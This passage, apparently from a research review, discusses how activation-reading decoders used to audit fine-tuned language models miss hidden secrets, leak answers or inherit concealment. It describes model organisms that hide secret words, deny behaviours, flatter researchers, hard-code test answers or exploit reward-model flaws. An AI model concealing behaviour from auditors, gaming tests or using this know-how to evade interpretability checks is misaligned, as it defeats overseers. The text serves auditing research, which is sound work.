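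An oracle with a blind spot can still seem confident, so an auditor can't rely on uncertainty to reveal the problem. Bersia and Gaintseva measured uncertainty as the entropy of the oracle's probabilities at the point where it names the word. For strict models in the hint setting, entropy fell from 3.8 for the base oracle to 0.9 for the same-secret oracle, which is like going from an even choice among 45 words to a choice between two or three. The same-secret oracle was nevertheless right slightly less often.

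Entropy did rise in the hint setting for the cooperative models trained on Taboo data alone, where the blind spot is largest. It went from 1.9 to 3.1, equivalent to an increase from about 7 candidate words to 22. It also rose for the other-secret oracles, to 2.5, so part of the increase was unrelated to the blind spot. In the same-text setting, where retrained oracles almost never found the word, entropy fell again. Because entropy can rise or fall when an oracle fails, an auditor can't use it to detect the failure.

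### Which weights and which layer

The paper is inconsistent about two training details that affect how to interpret these results, and it links to no code that would settle them.

The main text and the appendices describe the oracle's starting weights differently. If the oracle started from the target's weights, as the main text implies, it may fail to report the target's word simply because it kept the target's tendency not to say it. The adapter experiment counts against this explanation, because switching off parts of the oracle's own adapter would probably not remove a tendency stored in the weights underneath. That experiment and the appendices make it more likely that the oracle started from the base model's weights.

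The other detail is where the activations enter the oracle. The appendix lists layer 18, but the paper also says it follows the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, who inject activations after the second layer. The researchers recorded the target's activations at layer 18, halfway through Qwen3-8B, so the appendix may list the recording layer by mistake.

The results fit early injection better than injection at layer 18. The probe identified the secret word with about 98% accuracy at the oracle's layer 4. If the activations entered only at layer 18, information about them could reach layer 4 only through the words the oracle had already written. Switching off the adapter in layers 12 to 17 also made the secret word more probable, which is hard to explain if those layers come before the injection.

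The injection layer matters for the claim that the fault lies in how the oracle turns information into words. With early injection, layers 18 to 23 come long after the oracle has taken in the activations. If the activations were injected at layer 18, those layers would be the first to process them, and the fault could equally lie in how the oracle reads the activations.

### Learning to ignore what is always there

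Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot in oracles that started from the fine-tuned weights, and they propose an explanation that could apply to both studies. In simplified form, it splits the target's activation on a text x into three parts:

activation(x) = m + s + d(x)

Here m is the average activation of the model without the secret, s is the part that fine-tuning added for the secret, and d(x) is the part specific to the text. The standard training labels are about the text, so the right answer depends on d(x) and never on s. An oracle that mentions s during training is therefore always wrong, so it learns to leave s out. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the argument still holds if s is stronger on some texts than on others, as long as s is present throughout training and no label refers to it. They offer this as an intuition, not a precise theory.

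#### A worked example

Suppose activations have a "moon" direction, with a strength of 1 in texts about the moon and 0 in all other texts. A decoder trained on the base model learns to mention the moon whenever the strength is above 0.5.

Fine-tuning then gives the target the secret word "moon" and adds 0.6 to the strength on every text. When the frozen decoder reads a text about cooking, it finds a strength of 0.6 and mentions the moon. This is wrong as a description of the text, but it is what the auditor wants to know.

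Now the auditor trains the decoder on the target's activations, using labels that describe the texts. The strength is 0.6 on cookery texts and 1.6 on texts about the moon, and only the labels for the moon texts mention the moon. To fit these labels, the decoder has to move its threshold between the two strengths, say to 1.1. It then describes every text correctly but never reports the secret.

Training did not raise the decoder's threshold for "ship", so it is still 0.5. The decoder can still find that word in another model whose secret is "ship". This matches the concept-specific pattern in the experiment.

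#### A constant input is not enough

The example also shows that the explanation is incomplete, because a component can be present in every example and absent from every label without the decoder learning to suppress it. If fine-tuning had added only 0.3, cookery texts would have stayed below the old threshold of 0.5. The decoder would have made no mistakes on them, so training would not have changed the threshold. The decoder learns to suppress the component only if it at first tends to name the concept and is penalized for doing so.

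Real decoders produce probabilities and have no sharp threshold, but the same point holds. With the usual training loss, each example pushes down the score of a wrong word in proportion to the probability p that the decoder gives it. As a simple model, let z be the word's score, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and let each training step change the score as follows:

new z = z − 0.1 × p

The table shows what happens to a word that the decoder is initially inclined to name and to one that it isn't.

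| Training steps | Word that starts at 50% | Word that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Training nearly eliminates the word that the decoder was ready to name and changes the other word much less. The step counts depend on the arbitrary factor of 0.1, so only the shape of the decline applies to real training.

### How well the explanation fits

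The explanation also accounts for why the other-secret oracles got worse at reading Taboo models with other secrets. All the Taboo models play the same game, so part of what fine-tuning added should be common to them. An oracle that learned to ignore this common part would get worse at reading those models too.

This explanation also predicts a larger blind spot when the secret is more active on ordinary text, because the oracles train on ordinary text. Another measurement by Bersia and Gaintseva allows a rough check. They averaged the difference between each target's activations and the base model's, then used the logit lens to rank the vocabulary. On off-topic prompts, "moon" ranked about 350th for the cooperative model trained on Taboo data alone, about 21,000th for the cooperative model trained on mixed data, and about 30,000th for the strict model trained on Taboo data alone. "Leaf"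 and "wave" show the same large drop, and the blind spot is also largest in the first type of model. "Flag" fits only partly. "Book" doesn't fit at all, because it ranks very low in every type of model but has as large a blind spot as the other words.

Another result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. For the cooperative models trained on Taboo data alone, the base oracle gave the secret word an average probability of only 0.02% to 0.14% on off-topic prompts, even when asked for it directly. If decoders are this unlikely to name the secret on ordinary text, there is little for training to penalize.

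There are several possible answers, and no measurement yet distinguishes between them. Most of the quoted off-topic prompts are sums and simple facts, and the secret may be more active on the web pages and conversations used in training. Small penalties could also add up over a million examples. Finally, the retrained oracles had to learn to read activations from scratch, and may have gone through a stage when they repeated whatever concept was strongest.

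If the penalty is the cause, some training questions should do more harm than others. Yes/no questions should create almost no pressure against saying "moon", because a decoder is very unlikely to answer them with that word. But when asked to predict nearby words, a decoder that detects "moon" may well guess words about the moon and be wrong. This task makes up most of the training data in the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. Training two decoders on the same target, one with this task and one without, would directly test whether the penalty is the cause.

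### What this means for a short run

If penalties cause the blind spot, it should grow as training continues, so a base-trained decoder that can already name the secret would lose only part of that ability in a short run. No experiment has confirmed this inference. Bersia and Gaintseva trained every oracle for 18 hours, so their results don't show how large the blind spot would be after half an hour.

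Stopping training early may not keep the benefit while avoiding the harm, because both can come early. Training pushes hardest against a word when the decoder names it most readily, which is at the start. In the simple model, the word that starts at 50% loses 11 points in the first ten steps and only 9 in the last 900. Bauer and colleagues found that most of an oracle's improvement also comes early.

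Bersia and Gaintseva could probably find out how the blind spot develops, because they saved each oracle every 5,000 steps, or every 80,000 examples at 16 examples per step. Testing these saved versions on the hidden word would show whether recovery falls gradually, falls suddenly or was never good. Even the earliest version would have had more training than a short run of 50,000 examples, so an auditor would need versions saved more often.

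It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond this experiment, because all the oracles and targets came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and every secret was a single word planted by LoRA training. If the proposed explanation is right, the danger depends on how often the hidden behaviour shows up in the activations. A general tendency to flatter users might be present in most conversations, and the decoder would then be at high risk of learning to treat it as normal. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase would be absent from nearly all the training texts, so the decoder would have little chance to learn either to ignore it or to read it.

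### Labels that name the secret

The oracles with blind spots were trained on labels that never mentioned a secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead gave their NLA a bonus for naming secret words. In the worked example, mentioning the moon for a cookery text would then earn a bonus instead of a penalty, which may help explain why their NLA got better at naming secrets.

The two studies differ in more than the reward. With six training models, the secret varies between examples, so no single word is always present. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also never trained on the models used in the final test, so their NLA could not adapt to those models' secrets. The two studies used different kinds of decoder too, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

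An auditor who doesn't already know the target's secret can't write labels that name it. A possible compromise is to train the decoder on both ordinary questions about the target and examples from model organisms, with labels that name the organisms' secrets. These examples might teach the decoder that a word present in every text can still be worth reporting. Neither study tested whether this would offset the effect of the ordinary questions.

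An NLA trained further on the target without any such reward could also fail to report the secret, for a different reason. Its training doesn't penalize mentions of the secret, because the loss depends only on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. But if the secret's component is the same in every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add it regardless of the description. Omitting the secret then doesn't worsen the reconstruction, and the verbalizer can use the space to describe the text. If the auditor trains only the verbalizer and keeps the base model's reconstructor fixed, the reconstructor can't learn to add the component, and naming the secret may still improve the score. This follows from how the NLA's loss works, but Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments covered only Activation Oracles.

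## Starting the decoder from the fine-tuned weights

An auditor building a decoder for a fine-tuned target can start from the target's own weights instead of the base model's. This requires no base model, and the decoder begins with the same internal representations as the model it will read. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that Activation Oracles built this way tend to miss the target's hidden behaviour.

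### How to build one

The auditor follows Karvonen and colleagues' recipe but uses the target wherever the recipe uses the base model. The software adds a new LoRA adapter to the target and trains only that adapter. The fine-tuned weights stay in place throughout. The new adapter is off while the software records activations and on while the decoder answers.

Let W be a weight matrix of the base model, D the change that fine-tuning made to it, and BA the new adapter, leaving out its scaling constant. Then:

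target = W + D

decoder started from the target = W + D + BA

decoder started from the base model = W + BA

Both decoders can train on the same questions and the same activations from the target, but they differ in whether D is present while the decoder answers. If the developer fine-tuned with LoRA, D is itself an adapter, and the auditor chooses between the two decoders by leaving D on or switching it off while the decoder answers. The auditor could easily use the wrong setting without noticing.

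If the developer changed all the weights, starting the decoder from the target's weights saves memory, because the auditor needs one copy of the model instead of two. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, the saving is about 16 gigabytes. It doesn't save training time, because the new adapter has to learn to read activations from scratch, which takes a full training run.

### Does a model explain itself best?

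The main argument for this approach is that a model should be good at interpreting its own activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a direction from the target's activation space and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. The training directions came from a sparse autoencoder and already had descriptions.

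The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 held-out directions and on two new kinds of input, full activations and activation differences. For the held-out directions, a language model judged how closely each description matched the existing one. For the other inputs, a second model used the description to predict how strongly each token of a text would activate the vector, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The table gives all scores out of 100, along with the similarity between each explainer's activations and the target's.

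| Explainer | Similarity to target | Held-out directions | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

The target was far better than Qwen at explaining its own activations, and better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is almost nine times its size. A shared representation space seems to be a large part of the reason. The Llama model needed an extra matrix to convert the target's vectors into its own format. It scored 33.8 on full activations when the researchers started with a matrix already trained to match the two models' activations, and 12.6 when they started with random numbers.

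Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training directions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

The advantage held for two other tasks. In the first, the explainer predicted how the target's output would change if the researchers replaced one of its activations, and in the second, how it would change if they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. When Qwen3-8B was the target, its own predictions were exactly right 64% of the time on the first task and 83% on the second, compared with 54% and 58% for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. When Llama was the target, it beat Qwen by about seven points on both tasks.

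#### A fine-tune and its base are close relatives

The target's weights and the base model's are more alike than Llama's and Qwen's, so the closest comparison in the table to an auditor's choice is between Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned Instruct version. The two did equally well on held-out directions, and the Instruct version was only two to three points worse on the other inputs. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since the researchers questioned the Instruct version in a chat format.

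With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a decoder started from the fine-tuned copy did better than one started from the target itself. The decoder started from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 57 on held-out directions, compared with 43 for Gemma-2-9B and 34 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch in activations.

In these comparisons a fine-tuned model explains its base, but an auditor needs a decoder that explains the fine-tuned model. There is no obvious reason that should be much harder, and a light LoRA fine-tune probably changes activations less than full instruction tuning does. So for most of the targets in this literature, starting from the target's weights should improve ordinary reading by a few points at most. It could help more with a target like Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of additional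 tokens.

Li and colleagues trained all their explainers on the target's vectors with the same descriptions, so the experiment measures fairly cleanly what the starting weights contribute. But it did not test explainers on information they had learned to hide.

### The copy inherits the target's habits

A Taboo model has learned never to write its secret word, and a decoder copied from it starts with the same behavior. The standard oracle training may not remove this behavior, because the training questions are about ordinary text and rarely require the word. A decoder copied from a strict Taboo model might also refuse questions about secrets. Conversely, a decoder could give an answer that comes from the copied weights rather than the activation. This is a concern with the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5.

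Further training can overcome a model's habit of concealment if it rewards disclosure. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B describe their own unusual behaviour when asked. When they attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, all of which had learned not to confess, 50 described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. However, the adapter was trained on examples of models reporting their hidden behaviour, and the standard Activation Oracle data contains no such examples.

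### Oracles that share the target's quirk

Fornasiere and colleagues tested target-initialized oracles on two quirks that Szablewski and colleagues had planted in OLMo2-1B: a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Each quirk had seven versions, each made with a different training recipe. One recipe built the quirk into OLMo's own preference training.

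The submarine quirk was much stronger than the Italian food quirk. The built-in versions mentioned submarines in 80.5% of answers about military topics and favoured Italian food in 11.5% of answers about food. The other versions of each quirk were within six percentage points of these rates. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

#### Three oracles and two families

The researchers built one oracle from an Italian-food model and one from a submarine model, using the version of each that was trained only on example conversations. They built a third from a clean OLMo checkpoint, saved after instruction tuning but before preference training. They used the standard recipe for all three.

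Each oracle then read activations that the models in both families produced on prompts unrelated to either quirk. A language model tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's descriptions, and another model graded its answer. The researchers recorded activations at layers 7 and 14 and kept the better result for each model.

| Oracle started from | Reading Italian-food models | Reading submarine models |
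|---|---|---|
| Clean checkpoint | Detects the quirk | Detects the quirk |
| Italian-food model | Consistently worst of the three | About as good as the clean oracle |
| Submarine model | About as good as the clean oracle | Consistently worst of the three |

Each oracle built from a quirky model was poor at finding that model's quirk but still found the other model's. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that building an oracle from a quirky model makes it worse at everything. Preference training doesn't explain the pattern either. The two quirky starting models had gone through it and the clean oracle's had not, but if it were the cause, the quirky oracles would have done worse on both families.

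The blind spot also extended to models other than the one that supplied the weights. The Italian-food oracle missed the preference in versions of the model that had learned it from documents or preference pairs, although the oracle had never trained on their activations. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem by reading a different model with the same quirk. The Italian-food preference caused a blind spot even though it seldom affected the model's answers.

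#### Raw activations and differences

The result held for both raw activations and activation differences, but the raw activations are better evidence because all three oracles received the same vectors. For the differences, the researchers subtracted the activations of whichever model each oracle had started from. The Italian-food oracle therefore received the difference between the activations of two models that both prefer Italian food, and much of the quirk may have cancelled out.

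Fornasiere and colleagues expected this to lower the scores. They argue that some of the quirk should remain after the subtraction, because models trained in different ways probably represent it differently. They left out the case where the oracle's starting model was also the target, since the difference would have been zero.

#### The check on Taboo models

The researchers repeated the experiment on Taboo models made from Gemma 2 9B, this time with a separate oracle for each model. They recorded activations on prompts demanding the secret word and prompts asking for a hint, and gave the oracles only raw activations.

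On both kinds of prompt, the oracle built from the target did much worse than the one built from the base model. Oracles built from other Taboo models also tended to do worse than the base oracle, which Fornasiere and colleagues attribute to the secret-keeping that all these models share. No oracle recovered any word on unrelated prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the oracles.

The Taboo check matters because it uses a larger model and a secret that the target conceals. The OLMo models have only about a billion parameters, and each quirk had only one oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues also call their experiment a worst case, because every starting model fully expressed its quirk. They don't know how well an oracle would work if it started from a model that was only beginning to develop the behaviour.

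### Weights or activations?

Each quirky oracle started from quirky weights and trained on quirky activations, so the experiment can't show which caused the blind spot. Fornasiere and colleagues suspect the activations, arguing that the oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in every training example. Bersia and Gaintseva's results support this explanation if all their oracles started from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, as their appendix indicates.

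| Starting weights | Trained on the base model's activations | Trained on the target's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Finds many secrets (Karvonen and colleagues) | Blind spot (Bersia and Gaintseva) |
| Target | No published test | Blind spot (Fornasiere and colleagues) |

Training on the target's activations therefore seems to be enough to cause a blind spot, but the target's weights could still make it worse. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they used different models, prompts and Taboo training. A direct test would train all four kinds of oracle for the same Taboo model. If the oracle with the untested combination found the secret as often as the base oracle did, the copied weights would be harmless on their own.

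Switching from the base model's weights to the target's doesn't prevent the blind spot, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it improves reading only slightly. An auditor probably has stronger reasons to start from the target if they can't access the base model or don't have enough memory to run both.

### Moving the old adapter onto the new weights

The auditor can also use the target's weights without any training, by attaching the adapter of a base-trained oracle to the fine-tuned target. The result is W + D + BA, as in the target-initialized decoder, but BA was trained on the base model. Because the adapter wasn't trained on the target's activations, it can't have learned to ignore what is always present in them. The auditor also needs only one model in memory, even if the developer changed all of the target's weights.

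No one appears to have published a test of this with an Activation Oracle. The weights can be added together, but the resulting decoder may not work. The adapter learned to correct the output of W, and adding D slightly changes the vectors each layer passes to the next. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) presents a training method meant to keep adapters usable after their base model is updated, which suggests that ordinary adapters don't transfer reliably.

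The nearest evidence comes from adapters that describe a model's fine-tuning without receiving injected activations. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of models to each bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained one adapter across 4,660 of these models to name the topic, then attached it to 100 others. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to the same question scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

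The fine-tuned models in the training set all had LoRA changes of rank 1, the smallest possible, but the adapter also worked on changes of higher rank. On models with all their weights fine-tuned, it still did well for Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was nearly useless for summarizing news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy and colleagues got broader transfer by training on a more varied set of roughly 600 models. The standard AuditBench agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with their adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads the model's internals.

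These results show that an adapter can work on fine-tuned weights it was not trained on. But both adapters were trained on many fine-tuned models, so D kept changing during training and they had to learn to work despite the changes. A base-trained oracle's adapter has not been trained this way. An auditor could train the oracle on top of many model organisms in turn, which seems worth trying but would need a new training run.

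The untrained version is easy to test on a target made with LoRA. The auditor records the target's activations once and gives them to the base-trained oracle twice, first with the target's adapter off and then with it on. If the oracle names known secrets less often with the adapter on, the fine-tuned weights alone are enough to suppress the answer. If it also starts to fail on simple questions about the text, the oracle's adapter no longer works properly on the fine-tuned weights.

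### When no clean earlier model exists

A base-trained decoder avoids the blind spot only if the base model lacks the behaviour. A tendency to flatter users that developed during pretraining, for example, is already present in the base model and in every activation the decoder trained on. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that oracles are most reliable for behaviour that an identifiable fine-tuning step introduced. Because one oracle is usually used for many audits, a behaviour in its base model could go unnoticed in all of them.

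The starting model doesn't have to be free of quirks, however. The submarine oracle detected the Italian-food preference about as well as the clean oracle did. An auditor without a clean model could therefore build two oracles from relatives of the target with different training histories and take seriously any quirk that either detects. Both oracles could still miss a quirk that the two relatives share.

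#### An earlier checkpoint

The most natural substitute is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Fornasiere and colleagues' clean oracle came from a checkpoint before OLMo's preference training, which used about 380,000 examples. Encouragingly, it could still read models that had gone through that training and acquired a quirk. OLMo's developers publish the whole training pipeline, which is unusual. With most open models, the auditor may have only the pretrained version and the finished chat model.

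Going further back makes it more likely that the behaviour is absent but also makes the activations less familiar to the decoder. No experiment has measured which compromise works best, and Fornasiere and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The auditor can at least check how well each candidate uses the target's activations to answer simple questions about text.

#### A sibling model

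A sibling model shares an ancestor with the target but was trained differently afterward. Szablewski and colleagues tested siblings as the reference model for activation differences. They repeated OLMo's preference training with the examples in a different order and no quirk, then subtracted this model's activations instead of the ancestor's. The oracle's success was often about the same with either reference. The logit lens results changed much more.

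This sibling was ideal because the researchers knew its training data didn't contain the quirk. Two real models from the same developer may have learned from the same flawed data or the same reward model. Another organization's fine-tune of the same pretrained model would be a better choice, provided the behaviour didn't come from pretraining.

#### A decoder from another family

A decoder from an unrelated model family avoids copying the target's weights. But it must first train on the target's activations, and if the labels describe only the text, it could learn to ignore the hidden behaviour, as the other oracles did. It may also decode those activations less well, as Qwen did with Llama's.

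#### Planting known behaviours in the target

An auditor who has only the target can still make copies of it, fine-tune each copy to have a known behaviour, and train an adapter to report those behaviours. The auditor hopes the adapter will also report behaviours the target already had, although it is not directly trained to do so. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard task as answering questions about the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its starting model, and a behaviour in the starting model is not part of that difference.

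Shenoy and colleagues tested this approach on two AuditBench models. One gives unduly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other passes impossible coding tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Neither model ever admitted its behaviour when asked directly. The team planted other behaviours in copies of each model and trained an adapter to report only the planted behaviours.

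When attached to the original model, the adapter described the hidden behaviour in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% for adapters trained on copies of a clean model. Having the behaviour present throughout training reduced the adapter's success rate by more than half, but the adapter still described behaviour that the model itself had never reported. Even a rate of 8% could be useful to an auditor who asks a hundred questions and looks for answers that recur.

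The same idea could apply to an Activation Oracle. The auditor would train it on activations from the altered copies, with labels that name each planted behaviour, so the right answer would sometimes be unrelated to the text. Nobody has yet published a test of whether this would help the oracle detect a behaviour that all the copies share.

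## How adaptation can give the decoder the answer

Labels that name hidden behaviours might prevent a blind spot, but they can also leak the answer. If a decoder's labels, training texts or starting weights contained the target's secret, the decoder can name it without reading it from the activations, so a correct answer is no evidence of how well it reads them. This answer leakage is a particular problem in research on model organisms. Researchers know an organism's secret, so it can get into the adaptation in ways that an unknown secret could not, which makes the method look better than it will be in a real audit.

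### Labels that state the secret

Suppose an auditor trains an oracle on a Taboo model's activations with the label "The secret word is moon", then tests it on the same model with new prompts. The answer is still "moon" for every prompt, so the oracle can score 100% by always outputting that word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave their NLA a bonus for naming secrets during training, so they tested it on models whose secret words had never been rewarded.

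Labels can also reveal part of an answer. A decoder trained on models that hide "moon", "ship" and "clock" can learn that secrets are short, everyday nouns, which makes the next Taboo model's secret easier to guess.

Some leaks of this kind make a decoder look as if it is reading the secret word from the activation. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a probe that could tell their five Taboo models apart even on unrelated prompts, so each fine-tuned model seems to leave a fingerprint in its activations. A decoder trained on all five models, with their secret words as labels, could memorize which word goes with which fingerprint. It would then answer "moon" for one model and "flag" for another on identical text, without having learned to find a secret word in an activation.

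### Texts from the target's fine-tuning data

Labels that only describe a text can still contain the secret if the text comes from the target's own fine-tuning data. Suppose a developer fine-tuned the target on documents about the flaws of reward models. If an auditor uses those documents to warm-start an NLA, the training summaries will describe those flaws, and the NLA will learn to write about them.

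Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which auditing agents used a sparse autoencoder to investigate a misaligned model. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, and failed when its training data left out the documents that had taught the model about its hidden aim. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

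In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a decoder can gain from such texts. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and drinks, and fine-tuned a Llama model on their biographies and interviews. A decoder that had not seen these texts answered no questions about the people correctly. They then fine-tuned a decoder on a larger set of such texts before teaching it to read activations, and it answered an average of 24% correctly across six kinds of question.

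This result does not show that the adaptation succeeded, because the same decoder still averaged 27% when it read activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered the invented people. It should have scored zero, because those activations could not contain the facts. Each kind of question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for part of both scores. But the decoder could make those guesses only because the adaptation had taught it the list of made-up answers.

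The decoders in this experiment were older than Activation Oracles. Karvonen and colleagues' frozen oracles answered some questions about invented people without being trained on the facts, so decoders can read some fine-tuned knowledge. But Li and colleagues' work shows that if a decoder is trained on the target's facts, we can't tell how much of its score comes from reading activations.

### Hints in the target's own writing

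Text that the target writes is attractive training material because it resembles what the decoder will read in the audit, but a Taboo model's text is also full of hints about the secret word. One hint might be "It lights the sky at night and pulls the tides". In a text-prediction exercise, the decoder might receive the activations for "It lights the sky" and have to produce "at night and pulls the tides". After many such exercises, it will have learned to associate this target's activations with nights, tides and craters. If the auditor then asks for the secret word, a decoder built from a capable language model can work it out from those associations.

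Deleting the word "moon" from the data doesn't help, because Cywiński and colleagues trained their Taboo models on conversations in which the secret word never appeared. A filter would have removed nothing, so the decoder would have had the same evidence from which the target learned its secret.

A stronger filter removes all training text on the topic. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how to train an honest second personality into a model and question it about the model's behaviour. The researchers tested the method on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits fictional biases of reward models and denies doing so. In one version, they used training text from this model but excluded everything related to reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways). In another, they used only text from the original Llama, which had no knowledge of the fictional biases.

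The second approach is safer for a decoder too. An auditor can filter out a topic only if they know it, and even then some indirect hints may remain. Collecting activations by running the target on web pages or text written by the base model is easier. The secret is then absent from the text, so labels about the text can't reveal it.

But this kind of training also produced the blind spots, probably because mentioning the secret is always wrong when the texts are neutral. If the texts are full of hints, words related to the secret are often right, so the decoder may learn to produce them regardless of what the activation encodes.

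### Hints in the text under audit

The decoder can also get the hints during the audit itself through text inversion, which means reconstructing the nearby text and reasoning from it. Such an answer comes from the transcript rather than the adaptation, but adaptation can make text inversion more effective, because training the decoder to predict nearby words teaches it to reconstruct text.

To test reconstruction alone, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from Llama's activations. They gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, along with questions such as which currency a country uses. It answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a trained decoder that received the activations and an ordinary Llama model that received the original text. A benchmark like this can't show whether a decoder reads anything beyond the text.

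The scoring can add to the problem. Bazzani and Mossing score their NLA on Taboo by giving its description to a language model, which has three guesses at the secret word. A description that only repeated the target's hints could count as a success, because the language model would guess the word from them. In their experiments, the NLA named the word most often at the start of the assistant's turn, before the target had given a new hint, so repeated hints probably don't explain most of its success. They would be a bigger concern for descriptions taken from the middle of a reply.

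Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested directly for text inversion. They gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and found neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its answers to both kinds. An Activation Oracle had to judge from the activations on such a phrase whether information was missing. The activations differed between the two versions but the words were the same, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, so it seems to have relied on the words. Bauer and colleagues, who set out to address Jakkli and colleagues' criticisms of Activation Oracles, include a similar test in their benchmark and report that their improved oracle does substantially better on it.

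### Answers stored in the starting weights

A decoder that starts from the target's weights may already contain the secret before it receives any activation. Jakkli and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an oracle to investigate censorship in Qwen3-32B. The model contains information about subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, but it often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. They asked the oracle what Qwen was hiding in its replies about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps in Xinjiang.

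They then asked the oracle the same questions without giving it any activations. It revealed censored facts more readily than before, and its answers on Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, so it already had this knowledge, and learning to answer questions about hidden information had apparently weakened its censorship. An ordinary Qwen model that saw only the transcript did about as well on most prompts as the oracle with activations. An oracle's revealing answer therefore doesn't have to come from an activation, though three prompts are too few to say how common this is.

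An answer that comes from the decoder's own weights may still be useful for some audits. If those weights came from the target, the target normally learned any fact they contain, and the auditor has still discovered it. But the auditor can't conclude that the target was using that fact when the activation was recorded. The censorship test was meant to reveal what the model was representing while it refused to answer, and an oracle can't show that by repeating facts about Tiananmen from its own weights.

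### Choices made by someone who knows the secret

Researchers can leak the answer through their choice of layer, token position, prompt and checkpoint, even if they never put it into the data or the weights. If they know the secret and keep whichever combination makes the decoder output it, that choice contains information about the secret.

Suppose a useless decoder has a 5% chance of naming the word by luck under any one combination. A researcher who tries 20 independent combinations has a 64% chance of seeing the word at least once. If they report only the successful combination, the result looks like a discovery. An auditor who didn't know the secret would see 20 sets of answers and have no reason to prefer the correct one.

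Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings and checkpoint on Taboo models that they kept out of the final test. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a different precaution in searching for secret words without a decoder. Its method divides a model's activations into regions and lists the words closest to each one. The researchers ran 21 Taboo models and their base model on the same transcripts. Then, without using the secret, they kept only the regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model and none from the base. For 17 models, at least one of the remaining regions had the secret word among its top four words. Counting all 17 as successes is somewhat generous, because an auditor would still have to recognize which region mattered.

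### The NLA audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The best-known audit with a target-initialized decoder shows how hard it can be to tell where an answer came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had made for an auditing game. The model's early training included documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these and hide why. Finding odd habits was not enough to win; an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

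#### What went into the decoder

The NLA's starting weights and training activations both came from the misaligned model, but its training texts were generic and did not include the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' usual mixture is about 95% pretraining-style text, and the rest comes from conversations with earlier Claude models.

This rules out leakage through the texts and their summaries, but not through the weights, which the researchers acknowledge have "implicit knowledge" of the fabricated documents. Earlier findings also guided the choice of layer and token. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias there. They first tried it at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the same group had often seen such features. When they trained NLAs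 two thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth for this method, the output included some of the model's individual biases but never the idea of exploiting reward models. An auditor without the earlier findings might well have chosen the later layer and missed the main result.

#### What the agents found

The auditing agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked knowledge of the auditing game. In a typical successful run, the agent requested a recipe, found chocolate in the response, applied the NLA across that response and got descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

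Success depended on the agent's tools and on how much of the misaligned model's training data it could search:

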